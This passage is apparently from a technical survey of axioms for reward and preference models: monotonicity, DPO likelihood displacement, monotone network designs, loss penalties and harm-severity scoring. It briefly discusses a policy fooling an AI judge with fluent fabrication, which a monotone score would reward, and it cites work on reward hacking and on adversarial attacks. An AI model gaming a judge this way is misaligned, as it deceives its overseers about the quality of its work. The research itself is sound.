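Noothigattu and colleagues study models that give each option a free score, and they use a stricter definition. If the only change to the data is more wins for A over B, A's lead over every other option must not shrink, and B's must not grow. They prove that maximum-likelihood fitting satisfies this for a large class of models, including Bradley–Terry.

The argument is easiest to follow with three options, A, B and C. Only score differences matter, so we can fix A's score at zero. Extra wins for A over B lower B's score. C's results against A and B have not changed, so when B's score falls, C's best-fitting score falls too, and A gains on both. The step about C fails when options share weights, because C's score can no longer move independently.

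Even this version can score B above A when most people prefer A. As in the colour example, this can happen if B beats a third option often enough.

### Features that keep the guarantee

Free scores give no information about responses that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues wanted a monotone model that also generalises to new responses. They use a linear score with a penalty on large weights and, optionally, a penalty for giving different scores to responses that the developer considers similar. Whether this model is monotone depends on the features.

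The paper's main theorem requires a condition on the matrix $X$ of inner products between the responses' feature vectors. For every $\lambda > 0$, the inverse of $X + \lambda I$ must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. The paper explains the condition by analogy with heat. A comparison favoring response A over response B pumps heat into A and out of B, and the heat spreads to related responses, but none of them can warm up more than A does.

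Sorting options into separate groups satisfies the condition. For example, a video's score could be the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own, so that a new video's score reflects what people think of the channel. With a single numerical feature, however, the guarantee holds only if the feature takes at most one positive value, one negative value and zero. A quality rating from 1 to 10 therefore fails, even if the scale is recentred.

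Using two groupings at once can also break the guarantee. Fageot and colleagues prove this with five options, which could be videos that each have a channel and a topic. Suppose the data contain one numerical comparison for each of the pairs 1–2, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–5, and an annotator revises the verdict on videos 2 and 3 by one point in favour of 2. Solving their equations gives these changes (the labels are invented):

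| Video | Channel | Topic | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Cookery | −0.15 |
| 2 | P | Chess | −0.05 |
| 3 | P | Travel | −0.52 |
| 4 | Q | Travel | −0.17 |
| 5 | R | Travel | −0.16 |

The new feedback favours video 2 but lowers its score. All five feature vectors have the same length, so a single gradient step on this comparison would have raised the score. The full refit lowers it because the model also has to fit the older comparisons. The new verdict counts against travel videos, which lowers the scores of videos 4 and 5, and the earlier verdicts link video 2's score to theirs.

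Developers can repair any set of features by giving each response its own extra feature and making the shared features weak enough by comparison. However, the extra feature carries no information about other responses, so the repair loses some of the generalisation that shared features are meant to provide.

Fageot and colleagues tested how often the guarantee holds for random features, using 2 to 15 options and 1 to 15 features drawn from a normal distribution. It was likely to hold when features outnumbered options and rarely held when options far outnumbered features. Preference datasets usually resemble the second case, since they contain far more responses than the model has features.

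Two simulations also measured accuracy. In the first, with 25 options and 500 comparisons, a model with both shared and individual features recovered the true scores better, averaged over 100 runs, than a model with only one kind. In the second, with 20 options in 10 groups and 1,000 runs, knowing the groups greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. These results show that a monotone model can generalise, but the simulations drew the true scores from the same kind of model that performed best, and neither used human judgements. The first also used random features, which do not guarantee monotonicity, so only the model in the second is certain to be monotone.

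### Falling probabilities in direct preference optimization

DPO computes a response's score from the policy's probabilities, so if the preferred response's score falls, the policy has become less likely to produce that response. The DPO loss can still decrease when this happens, because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. For example, the loss decreases if the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one becomes a thousand times less likely.

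Bareilles and colleagues recorded the scores of the preferred and rejected responses before and after each gradient step in six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged comparisons. The preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both responses also fall on test data.

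Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall likelihood displacement and trace it to similarity between the two responses. They add up the network's internal features over the words of each response, giving $h^+$ for the preferred response and $h^-$ for the rejected one, and define a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = h^{+\top} h^- - \|h^+\|^2 = -\,h^{+\top}(h^+ - h^-)$$

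This is the one-step condition from above with its sign reversed. It leaves out some terms of their full analysis, but it predicted the outcome well. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, and the preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of characters that differ between the two responses did not predict the drop in probability.

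Similarity only partly explains the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates on isolated pairs behaved as expected, but updates on many pairs interfered with one another through related responses. Razin and colleagues observed displacement even with a single pair, so interference may worsen the problem but is not necessary for it.

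When one response loses probability, others gain it. When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, but the update follows the difference between them, which leaves out the shared part and may have little to do with refusing.

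The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to unsafe prompts, and always labeled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. When both answers were refusals, as in over 70% of the pairs, a separate reward model picked the better one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

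### How much harm does the fall do?

A fall in a preferred response's probability does no harm if the probability moves to equally good responses. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower likelihood for preferred responses tends to make outputs more diverse and to help on unfamiliar inputs. A fall is more likely to do harm in mathematics. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, only a few responses to a problem are correct, and several earlier studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

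Training length seems to matter a great deal. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes. The DPO-trained model won 51.8% of comparisons against the original model after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A variant called SquaredPO, which strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, stayed at about 51%.

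After one pass, the two methods scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks as well, so displacement did little harm in short training. The later gap is harder to interpret because SquaredPO never did much better than the original model, and some of its advantage may come from changing the model less.

Other results suggest that keeping the preferred response's probability from falling helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When trained with DPOP, a variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability, the model solved 53.6% of the problems, compared with 49.8% when trained with DPO. With only five runs per method, the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

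Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an extra term that held the likelihood of the preferred responses roughly steady. Accuracy at extracting facts from financial filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Accuracy can evidently fall that much even when the preferred responses do not become less likely. Yuan did not train a model without the extra term, so we cannot tell how much damage the term prevented.

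### Is the axiom worth having?

Only score differences matter, so a drop in A's score has no effect if every other score drops by the same amount. In the example with five videos, video 2's score fell by 0.05, but the other four fell by more, so video 2 gained on all of them. It fell only relative to options with no shared features, whose scores did not change. The definition of Noothigattu and colleagues is more useful for a reward model because it depends on whether A gained on each of its rivals.

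Unlike reward scores, a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so if A becomes less likely, other responses become more likely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore states monotonicity for the policy: moving a response up in someone's ranking must not reduce its probability.

Even then, the axiom can forbid a sensible inference. Suppose the single feature in the first example is rudeness, so that A is somewhat rude, B is very rude and C is polite. An annotator who prefers A to B has given evidence that rudeness is bad, so a learner that generalises should move C above A. The score then falls as rudeness rises, as monotonicity in an attribute would require, and an annotator who dislikes rudeness would have no reason to regret choosing A over B.

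Now suppose A and B are both refusals and the feature measures how firmly they refuse. An annotator prefers A because it is better written, and the learner infers that refusing is bad. The algebra is the same, but here the inference is wrong. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases from one such comparison, but it could if A were compared with a response that complies with the unsafe request. In Razin and colleagues' data, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, so they were less likely to cause displacement.

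## How can an axiom be enforced?

Ordinary training does not reliably produce a reward model that satisfies dominance. In the example with responses E, F, G and H, F was better than E on both helpfulness and harmlessness, yet the best linear fit gave both ratings negative weights and scored F lower. To prevent this, a developer can build the axiom into the form of the score, add a penalty to the loss for breaking it, or add comparisons that illustrate it. Only the first option gives a guarantee for every input, and that guarantee is narrower than it sounds.

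### Ethical rules as shape constraints

A shape constraint limits how a function can slope or bend, regardless of the data. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, proposed using such constraints to encode ethical rules such as "do not penalize good attributes". For an input $z$ that should count in someone's favour, and all other inputs $x$, they require

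$$f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } x, z \text{ and } \delta > 0$$

This is monotonicity in an attribute. They call it deontological because it is a rule about how the model treats each case, whereas most fairness criteria concern average outcomes for groups.

In their main example, Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network on 19,064 students to predict who would pass the bar exam from an admission test score and university grades. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 above those with 3.5. Data were sparse in parts of the range, so the network could fit noise there. A simpler model with monotonicity constraints on both inputs predicted 94.97% of test cases correctly, compared with 94.89% for both the network and the same simple model without constraints. The constraints therefore did not reduce test accuracy in this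 case. Wang and Gupta warn that they can if the data are biased, since the test data will contain the same bias.

The rule constrains the effect of harm only when all else is fixed. Suppose a reward is helpfulness minus half of harm. Risky answers that average 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harm will average a reward of 6, while refusals that average 3 and 0 will average 3. The reward falls as harm rises, as required, but the more harmful group still scores higher. Wang and Gupta prove more generally that monotonicity limits such gaps between groups but does not eliminate them.

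### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotone network has no negative weights. Its inputs are defined so that higher is better, which means harm is entered with a minus sign. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function that never decreases, so raising an input cannot lower a sum in any layer. To keep a weight positive during training, developers can let the optimiser adjust an unrestricted number $v$ and use $\log(1+e^v)$ as the weight.

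With E, F, G and H, training with non-negative weights produces a score of 0.017 times helpfulness, which ranks F above E. The weight on harmlessness would be negative without the constraint and is zero with it, so the score satisfies monotonicity by ignoring harm. To satisfy dominance as well, a developer can require every weight to be at least some positive number, for example 0.001, but neither axiom helps choose that number.

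Larger networks need a nonlinear activation function, and the usual choice is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. Here is a tiny network with helpfulness $h$ and negated harm $-d$ as inputs, both on scales of 10:

$$r = \max(0,\; h - 2d) + \max(0,\; 5 - d)$$

All its weights are non-negative, and its score never rises with harm. For a response with helpfulness 8, the first row of this table gives its scores (the second row belongs to a network described below):

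| | Harm 1 | Harm 3 | Harm 5 | Harm 7 | Harm 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU and reflected ReLU | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The first two points of additional harm lower the score by 6, and the last four don't lower it at all. Other weights would not change this pattern. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. The whole network is therefore convex at any depth, and each additional point of harm can lower the score by at most as much as the one before. For a safety score, most people would want roughly the opposite. Convexity also rules out diminishing returns to helpfulness.

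*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks also cannot approximate some convex functions, such as the maximum of two inputs. In these networks, raising one input always increases the output at least as much when another input is high as when it is low. They therefore cannot represent a rubric that gives full marks for either of two valid proofs, because adding the second proof raises the mark a lot if the first is missing and not at all if it is present.

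### Recovering every monotone function

Researchers long avoided the problem by using activation functions that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function if the activation is a hard threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1. But gradient descent can't train a hard threshold because its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, and smoother versions train slowly where they level off.

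Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU, which is flat on the left, and its reflection, $\min(0, z)$, which is flat on the right. Each activation therefore needs to level off at only one end. They also show that ordinary ReLU can be used throughout if every weight is zero or negative. With an even number of layers, the sign changes cancel, so the network's output still rises with its inputs, and each pair of sign changes turns one ReLU into its reflection.

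The second row of the table comes from a network with one layer of each kind:

$$u = \min(0,\; 4 - d), \qquad v = \min(0,\; h - 10), \qquad r = \max(0,\; 2u + v + 10)$$

For a response with helpfulness 8 and harm 7, $u = -3$ and $v = -2$, so $r = -6 - 2 + 10 = 2$. Harm up to 4 has no effect on the score, and each unit above 4 lowers it by two points until it reaches zero. The ReLU-only network could not produce this pattern, because the penalty per unit of harm increases from zero to two.

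The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Sartor and colleagues note that constrained weights make a network more sensitive to its starting values, and they propose a layer that learns which activation to use from the sign of each weight. On five standard datasets, it matched or beat the other designs they compared, though the margins were often small. On the reoffending dataset COMPAS, it reached 69.5%, against 67.8% to 69.3% for the other monotone networks.

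### Min–max networks, lattices and bounded units

Sill proposed an older design in *Monotonic Networks* (1997). It sorts linear functions with suitably signed weights into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum over the groups. For example, one group could contain only $h$, and another could contain $12 - 2d$ and the constant 2:

$$r = \min\big(h,\; \max(12 - 2d,\; 2)\big)$$

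A response with helpfulness 8 scores 8 if its harm is 1, 6 if its harm is 3, and 2 if its harm is 5 or more. The formula is easy to read as a score limit that falls as harm rises. Its drawback is that only one of its linear functions determines the score of a given response, so each training example adjusts only that function. A variant in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds a small monotone network after each maximum.

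A lattice is a look-up table with interpolation between its entries. With two attributes, the smallest one has four entries:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 5 |
| Helpful | 2 | 10 |

A harmless response that is halfway between useless and helpful scores 7.5, and a response halfway along both scales scores the average of all four entries, 4.25. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that the score rises in every attribute exactly when each entry is larger than the neighbouring entry that is worse on one attribute. This makes dominance easy to check and enforce. The entries also show how far the developer lets one attribute compensate for another. In this table, a helpful but harmful answer scores lower than a useless but harmless one.

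With $D$ attributes, however, the table has $2^D$ entries and $D\,2^{D-1}$ inequalities between neighbours. A rubric with 20 items would need about a million entries and ten million inequalities. Deep lattice networks avoid this by stacking layers, including small lattices, that each preserve monotonicity. They can be monotone in any chosen subset of the inputs and unrestricted in the rest (*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, 2021). This suits a reward model with an input such as length, because neither longer nor shorter responses are always better.

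For rubrics of pass-or-fail items, the closest match comes from auction design. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, wanted to predict what a bidder would pay for any bundle of radio licences, given that an extra licence never makes a bundle worth less. Their networks have non-negative weights, constant terms that are zero or negative, and a bounded ReLU, $\min(1, \max(0, z))$. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, one unit can express "either is enough" and another "both are needed":

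$$\min(1, \max(0, a+b)) \qquad\qquad \min(1, \max(0, a+b-1))$$

The first gives 1 for one pass or two, the case that ordinary ReLU could not handle. Weissteiner and colleagues prove that such a network can exactly represent any monotone value function that assigns zero to the empty bundle. If we treat a response as the bundle of items it passes, the theorem covers every monotone way of scoring a rubric. The proof uses two hidden layers, each with $2^m - 1$ units for $m$ items (1,023 for ten items), but $q$ units per layer are enough to fit $q$ examples.

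Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, trained networks of this type on pairwise comparisons, as one would train a reward model. A language model read a student's description of the courses they wanted, then chose between timetables for them. The rank correlation between the network's values and the student's true values rose from 0.27 to 0.39. Because the students were simulated, this is stronger evidence that the design can learn from comparisons than that it would learn what real people want.

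### The guarantee starts at the attribute scores

All these designs take numerical ratings of helpfulness and harm as inputs. In a reward model, a language model usually produces these ratings by reading the response, and none of the constraints apply to that language model. The guarantee therefore applies to the harm rating, which may not reflect the actual harm.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, provide a current example. Their method, GEAR, combines a judge's scores for rubric items and reduces the credit for an item if its prerequisites fail. Suppose a response gets 0.9 for using evidence, and having its facts right is a strong prerequisite for that credit. By default, a failed strong prerequisite leaves 20% of the credit. If the judge gives the facts a probability of 0.2, the evidence counts for

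$$0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.32$$

The rule is monotone because more confidence in the facts never lowers the credit for evidence. But Lv and colleagues take the judge's scores as given. If a fluent fabrication leads the judge to raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the evidence counts for 0.83. A monotone score never penalises a policy for fooling the judge, and a score that satisfies dominance always rewards it.

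Some developers may want to combine the attribute ratings with the language model's own features, in case the ratings miss something. The score can still be monotone in the ratings, but only when thousands of features are also held fixed. Rewriting a response to make it more dangerous will change those features too, so the guarantee doesn't cover any actual edit.

Another option is to constrain the language model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a non-negativity constraint inside a reward model. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) constrained T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They chose directions in its internal features to represent meanings and made the feed-forward layers monotone along them. They left the attention layers,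 which combine information from different words, unconstrained so that a word like "not" could still reverse a meaning. The success rate of adversarial attacks on the model's summaries fell from about 69% to 19%.

Cooper and colleagues state that the complete model is not monotone. Complete monotonicity would be hard to define, because sentences have no natural order from less to more harmful that a network could determine from their words. Their result suggests that partial constraints can make a model less fragile, but it does not guarantee how a score responds to harm.

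### A penalty in the loss

A penalty leaves the network unchanged and makes violations costly during training. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of pairs in which $y$ dominates $y'$. The hinge loss charges the model whenever $y$ fails to lead by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{(y,\,y') \in \mathcal{D}} \max\big(0,\; m - [r(y) - r(y')]\big)$$

With a margin of 0.25, a pair adds nothing if $y$ leads by 0.3. If $y$ trails by 0.1, the pair adds 0.35, multiplied by $\lambda$.

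Among E, F, G and H, the only dominance pair is F over E. If the Bradley–Terry loss counts each of the six pairs once and $\lambda = 1$, the linear fit becomes

$$r = 0.0110 \times \text{helpfulness} \;-\; 0.0035 \times \text{harmlessness}$$

F now leads E by 0.0075. That is short of the margin, because the other five pairs pull the other way, but the order is right. The weight on harmlessness is still negative, though, so of two equally helpful responses, the safer one scores lower. The penalty repaired the pair on the list without repairing the rule. (The linear programs that Nasipuri and colleagues used for unanimity have the same limitation, although they treat the listed pairs as firm constraints.)

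For a numerical attribute, a developer can instead check the score at a series of values and penalise any move in the wrong direction. *GC-ART* (2026), which adjusts the brightness of images, does this at 32 evenly spaced points and acknowledges that the curve may still fail to be monotone. It is easy to construct a failure. Suppose the training checks whole-number harm ratings, and the score is

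$$r(d) = -d + 2\sin^2(\pi d)$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the score falls by exactly 1 from each whole-number harm rating to the next, and the penalty is zero. But a harm rating of 0.5 gives a score of 1.5, which is higher than the 0 for a harmless response.

A penalty can, in principle, rule out violations across the whole input space. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) averages the penalty over a probability distribution that reaches every region of that space. If the slope has the wrong sign at some point, it also has the wrong sign nearby, so the average is above zero. A true average of zero therefore proves that there are no violations. But a training run only estimates the average from a finite sample. If violations occupy 0.1% of the space, 1,000 random checks will miss them all 37% of the time. Policy training can still find the violations that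 random checks miss, because it moves the policy towards high scores, including any that a violation creates.

Sartor and colleagues similarly object that developers usually apply penalties at points in the dataset, so the constraint may not hold on out-of-distribution inputs. The main advantage of a penalty is that it works with any network, as *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) emphasises. In a reward model, the penalty can therefore compare whole responses and train the parts of the model that process the text, which the constrained networks leave untouched.

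*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) combines the two approaches. Developers train with a penalty, then use a solver to check whether the finished network is monotone. If the check fails, they raise the penalty and train again. To keep the check manageable, the method splits the network into two-layer blocks and checks each one. If every block passes, the whole network is monotone. If a block fails, the network may still be monotone, because a monotone network can contain blocks that are not. Repeated training and checking can also take a lot of computation, and the inputs still have to be attribute scores.

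### Penalties from representation theorems

A hinge penalty suits a rule about which of two responses should score higher, but other axioms concern whether a whole set of answers fits together. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems to turn these axioms into penalties. Such a penalty measures how far a model's answers to a batch of invented questions are from fitting any single objective, so nobody has to label the right answers.

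The simplest case concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, a 60% chance of strong wind, and a 10% chance of both. Any two of these figures are consistent, but all three together imply a 110% chance of rain or wind.

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets that wins whatever happens. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $E_i$ and $b_i$ a bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake meaning a bet against. Andrews's penalty is the bettor's best guaranteed profit:

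$$L(p) = \max_b \; \min_\omega \; \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Without the limit on the stakes, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. The whole problem is a linear program. In the example, the best plan is to stake a third against rain, a third against wind and a third on both:

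| Outcome | Against rain | Against wind | On both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | −0.133 | −0.133 | +0.300 | 0.033 |
| Rain only | −0.133 | +0.200 | −0.033 | 0.033 |
| Wind only | +0.200 | −0.133 | −0.033 | 0.033 |
| Neither | +0.200 | +0.200 | −0.033 | 0.367 |

The bettor wins at least 0.033 every time, and this guaranteed win is the penalty. By linear programming duality, it is also the smallest $c$ for which the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most $c$. Here the model could change them to 56.7%, 56.7% and 13.3%.

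Andrews's next penalty tests choices under a budget, using a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has \$10 to spend. When tea costs \$2 and coffee \$1, it buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. When the prices are reversed, it buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. Each time, the other basket would have cost only \$8, leaving money for more tea or coffee. No score that rises with tea and coffee can explain both choices, because each basket would have to score higher than the other. To measure the violation, one counts a basket as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of the budget, and lowers $e$ until the contradiction disappears. This happens below 0.8, so the penalty is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

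This measure can miss a violation when costs are exactly tied. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from continuous distributions avoids the problem, provided the model always spends its whole budget.

The last version tests beliefs and preferences together, using a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model buys claims that pay \$1 if it rains or \$1 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
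|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$2 | \$1 | 4 | 2 |
| \$100 | \$1 | \$2 | 20 | 40 |

This passes the budget test, because the larger purchase was unaffordable with \$10. But someone who dislikes risk, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the last, would hold more rain claims than dry claims at twice the price only if they thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase implies the reverse, so no single set of beliefs fits both. The penalty again relaxes the test by a factor $e$, this time by ignoring differences in payoff that are too small. Each purchase contains twice as much of one claim as of the other, so the contradiction disappears at $e = 0.5$ and the penalty is 0.5.

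If these tests give a penalty of zero, no other test of the same answers could show that the model violates the axioms, but it could still violate them on other questions. Andrews recommends including several wordings of each problem, since a model may answer differently when only the wording changes. The paper describes the method but does not train a model with it.

The penalties suit a language model that states probabilities or makes choices, including one that acts as a judge, but they would do little for an ordinary reward model. A reward model that scores every basket and always buys the best one it can afford passes the budget test automatically, provided that more of each good always scores higher. The penalties also do not depend on the direction of a preference, so a model that consistently prefers more harm to less has a penalty of zero. Andrews accepts this, warning that "coherence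 is not enough". Dominance, by contrast, requires someone to decide whether more of each attribute is better or worse.

### Adding comparisons

The remaining option changes only the data. Developers construct pairs in which one response is better by design and add them to the training set. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, did this early on. They started from 905,000 questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where users vote for the answers they find useful. To pairs based on votes, they added five other kinds:

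- Relevance: an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- Groundedness: an answer that ChatGPT wrote with relevant sources beats one it wrote without them.
- Truthfulness: an answer beats a copy in which a language model has replaced true claims with believable false ones.
- Relevant context: an answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
- Thoroughness: an answer that combines the two most popular answers beats less popular ones.

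Rosset and colleagues call these rules axioms, although they are closer to working assumptions. They had people compare samples of each kind of pair and dropped any kind in which people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. They then trained the reward model with a hinge loss. For pairs based on votes, the margin was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes, so an answer with 100 votes had to score at least one point higher than an answer with 10 votes to incur no loss. For most machine-made pairs, the margin was 0.25.

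The next table follows a model with 220 million parameters as they added each kind of pair. The first column of results gives its agreement with people on difficult research questions, and the other two give its accuracy on new pairs built in the same way as the training pairs:

| Training pairs | Agreement with people | Groundedness pairs | Thoroughness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% | 70.0% | 25.7% |
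| + relevance | 34.2% | 77.7% | 47.0% |
| + groundedness | 56.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| + truthfulness | not given | 71.3% | 58.2% |
| + relevant context | 65.9% | 55.1% | 59.7% |
| + thoroughness | 66.8% | 53.4% | 97.4% |

The added pairs raised overall agreement with people from below chance to about the level of GPT-4, which reached 65.4%. But the final model was barely better than chance on groundedness pairs, even though its training data included such pairs. Accuracy rose to 79.0% when the model could also read the sources. Pairs added for one rule can evidently weaken another, and adding comparisons doesn't guarantee that the model will judge even new examples of the same kind correctly.

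In the example with four responses, counting the comparison between F and E three times instead of once gives almost exactly the same weights as the hinge penalty did. F moves ahead of E, but harmlessness keeps its negative weight. The extra comparisons enter the same loss as all the others, so the fit is still a compromise among them.

Constructed pairs also tend to differ in unintended ways. In the thoroughness test, a language model wrote the combined answer and people wrote the answers it was compared with, so a model could score 97.4% by preferring machine-written prose. A larger model's score on this test fell from 99.0% to 59.0% when Rosset and colleagues replaced a constant margin with margins based on GPT-4's ratings of the answers. They acknowledge that even large preference models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. Their truthfulness pairs control for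 this better, because a language model wrote both answers and the false one keeps the structure of the original.

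## How can reward be made to fall as harm rises?

The pairs that Rosset and colleagues added to their training data taught a model to prefer relevant and truthful answers. None of them taught it that one harmful answer is worse than another. To state that rule, write the reward as $r = g(d, z)$, where $d$ is the harm of a response and $z$ is everything else that affects the score. Monotonicity in harm requires

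$$d' > d \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d', z) \le g(d, z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Dominance requires the strict version, with $<$ in place of $\le$. Neither version constrains the reward until someone decides what $d$ measures and what belongs in $z$.

### What counts as more harm?

Harm could belong to the request or to the response. OpenAI's older safety training concentrated on the request, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues show a result of this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and it answered the drier version in full but refused the blunter one. If $d$ is the harm of the request, every response to a prompt has the same $d$, so monotonicity doesn't restrict which response should score higher. OpenAI switched to grading the response for GPT-5. The request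 still matters, though. Yin, Laban and colleagues point out in *BingoGuard* (2025) that a question about which knives are sharpest is less severe than one about building a bomb.

Harm also needs a baseline. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure it as how far an action leaves someone below a default level of wellbeing or the level an alternative would have given them, whichever is lower. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors favour Treatment 1. An earlier definition compares each treatment with no treatment, so Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once and find that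 Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have been cured by Treatment 2, while Treatment 2 harms 20%. The choice of baseline also matters for refusals. Declining to describe the signs of an overdose does no harm compared with silence, but may do a lot compared with a good answer.

When harm is uncertain, the ranking of responses can depend on how harm is measured. Suppose one response is certain to do 1 unit of harm and an equally helpful one has a 1% chance of doing 20. The first has the higher expected harm (1 against 0.2) and the second has the higher worst-case harm (20 against 1), so the two measures require opposite rankings. OpenAI's researchers graded responses on a four-level scale that combines severity and likelihood. As they describe the scale, a catastrophic but extremely unlikely harm fits both the lowest level and the highest.

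The last choice is what to hold constant as harm varies. Removing a dangerous step from instructions makes them less harmful but usually less helpful too, so few training pairs built from real responses will differ only in harm.

### Why safe-or-unsafe labels do not teach severity

Most safety datasets label each response safe or unsafe. A classifier minimises its loss on such labels by predicting "unsafe" with probability near 1 for every unsafe response, whether it is an insult or a recipe for nerve gas. When the classifier is less certain, the probability reflects how easy the violation is to recognise. An obvious insult might get 0.99 and a well-disguised recipe 0.7, so a reward that falls as this probability rises would favour the recipe.

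Yin and colleagues found this kind of disorder in real classifiers. They wrote severity scales for 11 topics and collected 988 responses with human-checked severity labels. For invasion of privacy, the four harmful levels run from discussing it, through general and detailed instructions, to instructions that someone could act on at once. Neither of two existing classifiers, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, gave "unsafe" a steadily higher average probability as severity rose. LlamaGuard3 also caught a smaller share of violations at the top level (75.3%) than at the level below (77.3%).

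For 279 requests, the test set had several responses of different severity. Ranking these responses by their probability of being "unsafe" gave the wrong order for 56 requests with LlamaGuard3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with Yin and colleagues' own classifier. Yin and colleagues had also trained their classifier to name the severity level, which it did fairly well and much better than GPT-4o, but its probability of "unsafe" did not reliably rise with severity. A developer who wants the reward to follow severity therefore has to train the reward itself on severity. The labels will be imperfect, since agreement among annotators on the order was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

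### Tightening the rules on the same response

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, avoid the search for responses that differ only in harm. They keep the response and change the rules. Their model reads a conversation, its last response and a written safety policy, and its score should drop when the policy becomes stricter. They build the training pairs as follows:

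1. For a category such as violence, a language model lists kinds of violation, adding more if some unsafe conversation fits none of them.
2. The language model sorts the list by repeatedly picking the most severe kind that remains.
3. It writes a series of guidelines. The first bans only the most severe kind, the second bans the top two, and so on.
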